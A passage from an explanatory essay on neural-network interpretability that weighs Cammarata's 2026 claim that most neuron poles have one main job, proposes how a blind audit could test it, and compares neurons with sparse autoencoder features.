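These cases show that a closer look can reveal a single theme in a neuron that seemed mixed, but not how often an observer would find such a theme by accident. A determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things. Dean Ball (2026) unintentionally illustrates this danger in *The Beauty of Something Grown*. To explain Cammarata's view, he invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then reveals that Italy produces all of them. To tell whether such a neuron responds to Italian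 products or the description merely fits the list, we would have to check that it also fires on other Italian products and does not fire on the same goods from elsewhere.

One could estimate how often interpreters find themes that aren't there by mixing the top examples of two unrelated neurons. Interpreters would look for a common theme in each set without knowing which sets were mixtures. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. A language model that can try hundreds of hypotheses might see patterns in many more.

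### Mixed neurons without superposition, and the reverse

Lawrence Chan argues in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that polysemanticity is different from superposition, which became popular as an explanation for it. Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several different things, while superposition is a claim about how a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A network can have polysemantic neurons without storing any extra concepts.

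Two concepts and two neurons are enough to show this. Let the directions be

cats = (0.71, 0.71)  cars = (0.71, −0.71)

The first neuron responds equally to both concepts, so it is polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is zero, so the concepts don't interfere, and the network can read each one perfectly even when both are present. The network has enough neurons for both concepts, but the directions it uses don't line up with individual neurons. Finding many polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition.

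A network can also store concepts in superposition when every neuron seems to have one clear meaning, which matters for interpreting Cammarata's results. For example, a layer of 100 neurons could represent 100 concepts, each by an activation of 1 on its own neuron. The layer could also store a 101st concept by giving all 100 neurons an activation of 0.1. The direction for this concept has length 1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, and overlaps with each neuron's own concept by only 0.1. A later part of the network can read it quite reliably if few of the other concepts are present. Someone examining the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly would correctly find one clear meaning per neuron, but the resulting labels would omit the 101st concept.

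If most neurons are readable, this would refute the claim that superposition is why neurons look mixed, and it would remove the main reason for thinking that researchers can't work with neurons directly. The network could still store some things in superposition. Huang and colleagues' probes give some reason to take that possibility seriously, since 16 randomly chosen neurons carried almost as much information about a concept as 16 neurons labelled with it. The hidden concept in the example also exists only as weak activations, which most scoring methods hardly test.

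### Several descriptions for one neuron

When a neuron has several meanings, some methods describe each one separately. PRISM (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) groups similar passages that activate a neuron and has a language model describe each group. It also measures how similar the descriptions are, which roughly indicates whether the neuron is polysemantic. NeuronScope (January 2026) also groups a neuron's activating text by meaning, then revises each description by checking it against the neuron's activations.

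*DUNE* (2026) splits a neuron into subunits that can each have their own description. The table shows its results for three neurons in layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M-IT, a very small chat model from Google. The score is an automated rating of how well the whole neuron can be explained before the split.

| Neuron | Score before the split | Subunits found | Subunits examined | What the whole neuron responds to |
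|---|---|---|---|---|
| 139 | 0.64 | 24 | 8 | Web styling and conversational prose |
| 331 | 0.79 | 19 | 4 | Passages on chemistry, biology and software |
| 543 | 0.93 | 24 | 6 | Mathematical notation and everyday prose |

The subunits have narrower themes, such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores. They are weaker evidence for arbitrary mixtures than they first appear, even though web styling has little to do with conversation, because the number of subunits is a poor count of a neuron's meanings. Neuron 543 has as many subunits as neuron 139, yet it scored 0.93 as a single unit. Even a neuron that responded only to four-digit years could be split into birth dates, film releases and football seasons. These three neurons also come from a model with 270 million parameters, and Cammarata's account allows for broader neurons in small networks.

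Grouping a neuron's firings by the topic of the text may be the wrong approach. The "John" neuron has at least two meanings when grouped by topic, computer security and the Bible, but only one when grouped by what it adds to the output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore group a neuron's firings by the circuit involved, meaning which earlier neurons cause it to fire and how later ones use the result. They call each group a mode. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, they found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that has far more causal effect than the others. Neurons with several important modes had only a few. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

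Even after a neuron's responses are divided into modes, someone has to decide whether two modes are related, and examining the trained neuron doesn't settle this. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A supporter of recursive generalization could suggest that one meaning grew out of the other, either because Colorado has tornadoes or because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". A supporter of superposition could reply that Colorado and tornadoes usually appear in different texts, so they can easily share a neuron.

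### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about how a neuron got its meanings. If a neuron gains meanings by generalizing, each new meaning should resemble one it already had. To test this, researchers could save copies of a model throughout training, describe a random sample of neurons in each copy, and ask judges whether a neuron's new meaning is closer to its own earlier meanings than to those of other neurons. Cammarata says this pattern "holds up everywhere I've seen", and the test would show whether the cases he has seen are typical.

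A second test would be to train the same model from several random starting points. If cats and cars share a neuron because both are pointed, they should keep sharing one across the models, but if the grouping is arbitrary, they should share one only in some. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in all five of their GPT-2 models. This doesn't settle whether the groupings are arbitrary, because the study compared whole neurons, and two models could divide the same related meanings among their neurons differently.

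The most direct test would be to change how often two things occur together. In the toy network, cats and cars could share neurons with little interference because they rarely appeared together. Researchers could train one image network on ordinary pictures and another on pictures in which cats often sit on cars. If superposition explains the sharing, the second network should tend to share fewer neurons between cats and cars, because sharing would now cause more interference. If 4e:55 responds to both because of their shape, the extra pictures should make much less difference.

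Shone and Dunlap tested neurons' outputs. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that writes two unrelated concepts should add both whenever either is needed, and other neurons will have to cancel the unwanted one. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is evidence against neurons routinely writing arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence about concepts like the 101st in the example above, to which each neuron contributes only a little, because a small contribution is easy to overlook next to a neuron's main one.

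Experiments on the newest models are also harder to interpret because many of these models are mixture-of-experts models. They divide the feed-forward block into separate parts called experts and use a router to send each token to only a few of them. A neuron in one expert therefore processes only part of the text, and it might seem to have one meaning just because the router never sends it anything else.

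inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this in two such models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. They have not yet repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata reports that models with and without experts look roughly similar, which suggests that routing can't be the whole explanation. A fair comparison would still have to show both kinds of neuron the same range of text.

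## Can 90 per cent of neurons now be explained?

The 90 per cent figure is Cammarata's estimate of the share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that have one main job. The 2023 figure of 1.7 per cent was instead the share of neurons with a written explanation that had passed a test. The two figures often appear side by side in his essay and in news reports about it, which suggests a fifty-fold improvement in three years. It is hard to say how much of that improvement is real, because almost everything about the measurement changed in between.

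Cammarata published the estimate on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026, in an essay that he calls a working hypothesis, and revised the essay on 30 October. HeadTopics reported in early November that the work had not been peer reviewed. On 10 November, Goodfire released the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, which contains far more measurement but studies a different model.

### What the audit claims

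The table gives the claims and the units they apply to.

| Model | Units examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 7% have two related jobs |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | About 2–4% not yet understood |
| Sets that Cammarata studied more closely | Strong activations only | About 97% are not arbitrary mixtures |
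| GPT-2 XL | 500 randomly chosen neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. He names Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but gives no percentages for it alongside those for Qwen3-32B.

Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles. If the audited ones are typical, nobody yet understands 2 to 4 per cent of them, or between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

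The 97 per cent figure uses a looser standard than the 90 per cent figure. It includes poles with two related jobs, because these are not arbitrary mixtures, while the 90 per cent figure excludes them. In the main audit, poles with one job and poles with two related jobs also add up to 97 per cent. Cammarata describes the sets behind the higher figure as relatively small.

The essay's opening summary describes the Qwen3-32B work as "preliminary audits" and does not give the number of poles examined or name a judge. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata worked alongside modern AI tools, so the person who proposed the hypothesis also helped judge the evidence for it. That is normal at an exploratory stage, but it is a reason to want an independent check before relying on the number.

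Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the number either. He removed it from a draft, then put a rough figure back because early reviewers felt unanchored without one. He asks readers to treat it only as a broad indication of a network's state.

### What counts as one job

According to Cammarata, the share of neurons with one job depends on how deep in the network they are, how many small circuits they take part in, how far into their weak activations one looks, and what one counts as "one thing". The auditor chooses the last two.

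Cammarata finds that including a neuron's weak activations usually adds related themes and only rarely makes a legible neuron illegible. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period.

Auditors commonly decide which activations are strong by taking either a fixed percentage of tokens, such as the top 1 per cent, or every token above a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum activation. Suppose that in 10,000 tokens of text, the Titanic neuron has activations between 15 and 20 on ten tokens about the Titanic, between 4 and 6 on 90 tokens about other voyages, and almost none elsewhere. The top 1 per cent includes all 100 of these tokens, so the neuron appears to be mainly about sea voyages. If the threshold is instead half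 the maximum, only the ten Titanic tokens are included, and the neuron appears to be about the Titanic alone.

Cammarata is somewhat against using a single standard for all neurons, because he thinks each neuron's own range of activations should be trusted. He may be right about how networks work. But an auditor who chooses each neuron's cutoff while looking at its examples can easily make the neuron look cleaner without meaning to.

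Independent evidence supports concentrating on strong activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on every pass through the model, and its loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9 per cent. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which also treats the two signs of a neuron's activation separately, reports that the top activations explain most of a model's computation. An audit of strong activations therefore covers the part of a neuron's behaviour that matters most on ordinary text, but it could miss rare cases in which weak activations matter.

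The wording of descriptions matters as much as the cutoff. thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of seeing a bargain purchase work better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues like this are among the most common he has found. If what a neuron tracks can be this elaborate, an auditor can try a great many themes on each neuron, and some of them will fit by accident. But an elaborate description is also easier to prove wrong. This one implies that the neuron should not activate when someone is delighted with an expensive purchase, or when a cheap one breaks after a week.

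In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together. This seems reasonable as advice on how to study a neuron, but as a rule for counting, it leaves auditors to decide by personal judgment whether a neuron has one main job with offshoots or two related jobs. They could count the Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode either way.

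The three categories for Qwen3-32B add up to roughly 100 per cent, and none of them is for poles with two unrelated jobs. If the auditors came across such a pole, they presumably counted it as "not yet understood". That label suggests that a unifying theme exists and that someone will eventually find it, which is the point in dispute. At most 4 per cent of poles could be affected, so the missing category doesn't threaten the main result. But the audit would be more informative with a separate category for these poles, since they would be evidence for superposition.

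Cammarata would probably think this puts too much emphasis on counting. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow", and that monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question". He suggests asking instead what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. If that is a neuron's job, we can't establish it by reading the text that activates the neuron alone. We would also have to change the neuron's value and see what happens downstream.

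### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

The new audit of GPT-2 XL is the most useful evidence about what caused the apparent rise, because it applies a recent test to the old model.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Current AI tools | Current AI tools |
| Question asked | Does the explanation predict the activations? | Does the neuron have one main meaning? | Does the pole have one main job? |
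| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

About 68 of the 88 percentage points in the rise separate the two results for GPT-2 XL. Its weights were the same both times, so those points must come from better tools, a different question, or both. Only the last 20 points could reflect a difference between the models, and the unit also changed at that step. thezvi, who is broadly enthusiastic about the essay, also concludes that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

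It is harder to say how much of the 68-point difference comes from the tools and how much from the question. Changing the question can make a large difference by itself. Cammarata's 70 per cent is only twice as high as a closer comparison, the 35 per cent of neurons for which Anthropic's raters found a clear hypothesis in 2022.

But in a 2023 Anthropic study that Cammarata cites, a human rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, so at least half of that model's neurons would have failed even a lenient test. The result may not apply to GPT-2 XL because the model was so small, but it would be wrong to assume that patient human raters would have found most neurons readable.

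Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring the new descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons with the 2023 method, using the same simulator and the same kind of text. At the old rate, eight or nine of the 500 would pass. If 300 passed, better tools would account for most of the rise, but if only 20 did, most of it would come from asking an easier question. Researchers could also do the reverse, giving today's judges only GPT-4's descriptions from 2023 and asking them how many neurons have one main meaning.

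The change of unit has a smaller effect, but we can at least calculate it. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent of each other, then

share of neurons with one main job at each pole = 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent

Another 18 per cent of neurons would have one such pole, and 1 per cent would have none. The share with two is higher than 81 per cent if such poles tend to occur on the same neurons. If the poles are independent, Qwen3-32B's share is 11 points above GPT-2 XL's 70 per cent, rather than 20.

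Even the 81 per cent can include neurons with more than one meaning. Transluce's Llama neuron for the Pacific Northwest and the east coast has two clear poles, but someone could reasonably say that it has two meanings. The problem hardly arises for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons can't go far below zero and so have only one pole worth describing. Comparing 70 with 90 per cent is fair for someone planning to label every pole, but someone who wants to know how often a whole neuron is simple would have to compare 70 per cent with an unknown number that is probably well below 90.

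### How far the judge could be wrong

The GPT-2 XL result comes from a sample of 500 out of 307,200 neurons, which may sound too small. It isn't. If 350 of 500 randomly chosen neurons pass, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040

or four percentage points in either direction. The true share that Cammarata and his tools would have passed is therefore very likely between 66 and 74 per cent. It makes almost no difference that the sample is only 0.16 per cent of the model, because the margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population.

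This calculation takes every verdict as correct. A judge who finds a common theme in examples that don't really have one will report too high a share, however many neurons they examine. Let f be the chance that the judge sees one main meaning in a neuron that doesn't have one, and suppose that the judge never misses a real one. Then

true share = (reported share − f) / (1 − f)

The table shows what the two reported figures would mean for several values of f.

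| False themes (f) | True share if 70% reported | True share if 90% reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 90% |
| 14% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 57% | 86% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 70% | 0% | 67% |

The 14 per cent figure is how often both of Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a pattern in sets of random sentences. At that error rate, the correction is about the size of the sampling error for GPT-2 XL and smaller for Qwen3-32B. At an error rate of 50 per cent, the GPT-2 XL figure falls by 30 points. With AI tools proposing themes, Cammarata's error rate could plausibly be above 14 per cent, but nobody should assume it is as high as 50 per cent.

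The table also shows that the Qwen3-32B estimate is fairly robust. If a judge accepted half of all false themes and reported 90 per cent, 80 per cent of the poles would still have one main job. If the judge also missed real themes, the true shares would be higher than those in the table. Cammarata thinks such misses are common, and his Titanic and "pr" neurons are two examples.

### The objections, and the companion paper

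Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and his objection applies most directly to the 90 per cent figure. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

Cammarata grants in his essay that the exact percentage depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether one groups closely related idioms in two languages together. He doesn't think this matters much for interpretability, and considers it far more important why things share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, a person can learn to read even a neuron with several meanings.

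This is a good reply to someone who thinks that neurons are too tangled to understand. But it doesn't support the 90 per cent figure, because counting the explained neurons requires a rule for deciding which ones qualify. Nanda's criticism of the figure and Cammarata's view of how networks learn could both be correct.

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, has raised a different objection, that a large number of examples does not replace rigorous evaluation. The history of the field supports him. Cammarata now thinks he and others misread the cat-and-car neuron, a vivid example, for years. Huang and colleagues also showed that an explanation could look excellent on a neuron's top examples yet fail on about a third of the new phrases that fitted the explanation.

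The companion paper partly answers this objection. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by running experiments on them, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the non-activating passages were random text, but a description that is too broad can still do well on that test. More of the judge's selections would also be wrong in ordinary use, where most passages don't activate a given neuron. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time on both activating and non-activating passages. It would correctly pick out 95 passages and wrongly pick out 495, so only about one in six of its selections would be right.

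A harder test was to simulate the neuron token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that can be repaired, the predicted activations would repair about 0.006. The measure resembles OpenAI's ablation score, but it applies only where activations are high, so it shares the essay's focus on strong activations.

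The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, but it can't show that a description is complete. For example, the Llama neuron that adds "John" to the output does so for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool. An agent using a description that mentioned only the Gospel might well write text that activates this neuron very strongly, and nobody would learn that the description had left out the tool.

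None of these results is a new estimate of the 90 per cent, because they describe how well the descriptions worked overall, not what share of neurons had a description that passed, and they come from another model. Tigges and colleagues also make a more cautious claim than the essay about how many meanings a neuron has. They find a single or dominant mode in a majority of neurons, which could be anything above half, and write that the picture emerging from their work is "not that every neuron means one thing". They argue that the important firings of a neuron serve a small number of functions, which a short description can capture.

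Other researchers have found results consistent with the audit's, though they did not repeat it. Shone and Dunlap, in work published by Anthropic, found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search. This would be surprising if the descriptions of neurons were mostly wrong, but it doesn't show whether 90 per cent of poles have one main job or only 60 per cent.

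The essay's reception is even weaker evidence. Evžen Wybitul, an observer quoted by thezvi, said that OpenAI staff outside interpretability were ecstatic about the essay, while interpretability researchers thought it was fine. Wybitul put Leo Gao, a co-author of the 2023 GPT-2 XL paper, in the second group. This is a second-hand account of people's reactions, and it doesn't identify any error in the audit. It suggests that people who already knew the evidence for readable neurons were less surprised by the essay than people who didn't.

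Goodfire also has a financial stake in the result. IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks. This makes an audit by people without a stake in the result more valuable, though it is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

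### What a blind audit would need

The auditors would have to set the rules in writing before they looked at any neurons. The rules would include the model, the text, the cutoff for strong activations, the maximum length of a description and how to treat offshoots. The auditors could report results for several cutoffs if they named them all in advance. Publishing the plan first would remove the suspicion that someone had adjusted the rules until the number looked good.

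A sample of 15 neurons from each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, or 960 neurons and 1,920 poles, would be large enough. If 81 per cent of the neurons had one main job at each pole, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points. Sampling both poles of every neuron would also let the auditors measure whether the poles are independent instead of assuming that they are. The auditors should include rarely firing neurons in the total and also report them separately.

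Some of the sets should be decoys that combine examples from two unrelated neurons, and the judges should not know which sets are real. The share of decoys in which they find a single theme estimates f in the formula above. The sample should also include random directions in the same layer. If these seemed to have one main job nearly as often as neurons do, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, we would learn little about neurons in particular.

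Having at least two judges for every pole would help, but the auditors would need to correct the judges' rate of agreement for chance. Two judges who each said "one job" for a random 90 per cent of poles would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) without reading anything. The auditors could use a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance.

After that, each description should be tested on text that neither its writer nor the judges have seen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a simple version of this test. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from their strongest examples, then used only the description to classify 20 new passages for each neuron, ten in which it was active and ten in which it was silent. Average accuracy was 0.866 for neurons in the model under study, which is designed to have only a few neurons active at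 a time. The paper reports that this is 43 per cent higher than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 0.61 for the ordinary model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

That is far below the 95 per cent in the companion paper. The models are different, and GPT-4o-mini is a much weaker explainer than agents that can run experiments, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they show how much the share of explainable neurons can depend on the explainer, so a good audit would report both.

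The same paper also gives reason to be cautious about judging neurons by eye. Its researchers looked through the examples for 20 random neurons in the sparse model and found a specific concept for every one, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. Yet in the classification test, the descriptions for that model led to the wrong answer on about 13 per cent of passages. The sample was also small. Even if a tenth of all neurons had no clear concept, 20 random neurons would all have one about 12 per cent of the time.

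The test would be stricter if at least some of the silent passages were near misses. The Titanic neuron's description could be tested on passages about the Lusitania, and the bargain neuron's on passages about people who are pleased that they paid more. The auditors could then set a pass mark and report the share of poles that reach it, which would be a coverage figure in the same sense as the one from 2023. If they put GPT-2 XL through the same procedure, with both its old descriptions and new ones, they could also say how much of the rise since 2023 came from the models, the tools and the test.

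## Do features learned by a second network explain more than neurons do?

Researchers who expect superposition to be common have often explained the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, instead of the model's neurons. Early studies found these features much easier to explain than neurons. Later work has raised doubts about whether the features describe the model better.

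### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small Anthropic language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. For each token, the neurons' activations form a list of 512 numbers, x. The autoencoder converts this list into feature activations, f, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

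f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Each row of the encoder matrix E determines what activates one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features can be inactive on a given token. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant b. There are usually many more features than neurons.

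Training adjusts the two matrices and the constants b and c to minimize the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. Without it, the autoencoder could set every feature to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, notes that this term prevents the encoder from producing sparse labels that lose the original activation. The second term penalizes the total activation of all m features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ.

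The earlier toy network with two neurons and three concepts shows why the penalty matters. An input about cats gave activations of (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder could rebuild these exactly with one feature per neuron, at 0.5 and 0.87, or with a single feature in the cat direction, at 1. The penalty is 1.37λ for the first and λ for the second, so training favours the cat feature. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by halving all the activations and doubling the lengths of the directions.

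The penalty also makes feature activations slightly too low. If a concept is present with strength a and has its own feature with activation f, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest when f = a − λ/2. A concept weaker than λ/2 doesn't activate its feature at all. Many later autoencoders, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations on each token.

Reconstruction also cannot separate two concepts that always occur together. If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, two features would have a total activation of 2, while one feature pointing between them would have only 1.41. The penalty on total activation is therefore lower when the concepts are merged.

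Bricken and colleagues had also tried to make a second network unnecessary by training language models with very sparse neurons. Even when only one neuron fired at a time, neurons still responded to several things. A model with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token, shows why. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training a model to predict the next token can therefore favor a neuron that responds to several things, even without superposition. The squared error that an autoencoder minimizes does not necessarily have this effect.

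### Why features looked easier to explain

The human rater who gave this model's median neuron 0 out of 14 also rated the model's features. The rater, one of the paper's authors, scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, and judged each band of activation strengths separately. The median band for features scored 12, meaning the rater had a confident, specific hypothesis that also fitted the tokens the feature made more likely.

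Bricken and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude explain each feature and neuron, then use the explanation to judge which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is useful evidence because the autoencoder was trained only on the neurons' activations, not on their effects on the output.

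Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoder features scored significantly higher than neurons in two larger open models. This held even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token, which makes neurons sparser and easier to explain. Autoencoders with more features also scored higher.

Part of this advantage probably comes from each feature doing less than a neuron does. On random text in Bricken and colleagues' study, features were inactive on 88 per cent of tokens on average, and neurons on 54 per cent. The main autoencoder also had eight features for each of the layer's 512 neurons. A short phrase is more likely to fully describe a unit that is active only in DNA sequences than one that is active on almost half of all tokens. This makes features easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that their explanations cover more of what the layer does.

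The human ratings also came from one person, who rated features from a tiny model. The automated scores for activations need particular caution, because features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than features from the original model. Heap and colleagues later studied this problem.

### The same data, different features

A trained model has one set of neurons, but researchers can train many autoencoders on it. If the features were units that the model uses, separate autoencoders should learn roughly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

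The researchers paired the features of two autoencoders so as to make the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

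Autoencoders with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with different random seeds, shared only 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the proportion of features without a match. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of an average autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

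Many of the unshared features have good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87. The feature it was matched with in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. A high score can therefore show that a feature's explanation is accurate, but not that another training run would find the same feature.

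Autoencoders trained with the activation penalty shared a larger proportion of their features than TopK ones did. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller autoencoders trained with this penalty, had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap. But larger autoencoders overlapped less than smaller ones, which is evidence against the hope that they would converge on one complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are better seen as a useful way of dividing up the activations than as a list of what the model uses.

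Bricken and colleagues had more encouraging results when they compared two separately trained language models. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. Each feature had eight times as many possible matches as each neuron, which would raise its best correlation somewhat even by chance. Still, the comparison suggests that neurons aren't always more reproducible than features. Neurons stay the same when someone repeats the analysis of a model, but they can change a lot when someone retrains the model.

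### Duplicates and mixed features

An average score over all features can hide problems in the ones that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and weighted features by dominance, which is a feature's share of the total feature activation on a token. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of total activation, although the autoencoders had thousands of features.

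They then tested the explanations by giving a language model an explanation and three passages, on which the feature had low, medium and high activation, and asking it to rank the passages by activation. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model ranked the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest.

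The gap is small and varied by design, from about five points for TopK autoencoders to no significant deficit in two of the seven designs. A lower ranking score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, since a feature with one broad meaning could also be hard to rank. However, Zhang and Wang found a similar pattern in synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts and needed no language model as judge. In that data, dominant features were less likely to stay within a single concept.

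In the median autoencoder, a feature in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. Two features counted as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two features from an autoencoder on Pythia-160M show how this can happen. One was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In the test text they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added either direction to the model's activations in prompts where neither feature was active, the likelihood of the model outputting "aim" rose by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding.

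An auditor who read only the text that activates these two features would say they have different meanings, and could be right about both, but someone who looked at their effects might reasonably count them as one feature.

### Why the percentages have different denominators

The percentage of a model's features that researchers have explained is hard to compare with the percentage of its neurons, because researchers choose the number of features but not the number of neurons, which the architecture fixes. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons.

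Larger autoencoders add features for new concepts and also divide old concepts among several features, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for Base64 text. With 4,096 features, it had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits and one for Base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, it had many more. In another large autoencoder, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

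Splitting can change a coverage figure even if nobody understands more of the model. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, of which 600 have good explanations. A researcher trains a larger one in which the 600 explained features split into 9,000 narrow ones, and the 400 unexplained features split into 1,000. If the 9,000 all have good explanations and the 1,000 still have none, coverage rises from 60 to 90 per cent, but the unexplained part of the model's activity could be the same size as before.

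Researchers also have to decide which features to count. Of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder, 168 were never active in 100 million examples. Another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million and had other unusual properties. The researchers left both groups out of their ratings. If 3,200 features had good explanations, coverage would be 78 per cent of all the features, or 88 per cent of those that remained. Dead neurons cause a similar problem, but a language model at least has a fixed number of neurons, which can be reported alongside the number left after exclusions.

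Bricken and colleagues argue that the exact number of features may matter less than it seems, because a small autoencoder can usefully summarize the model's concepts and a larger one can show them in finer detail. That supports using several sizes, but it makes a single percentage even less informative. A fairer comparison would start with something the model does and count how many neurons, and how many features, we need to account for it.

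### How many neurons a task needs

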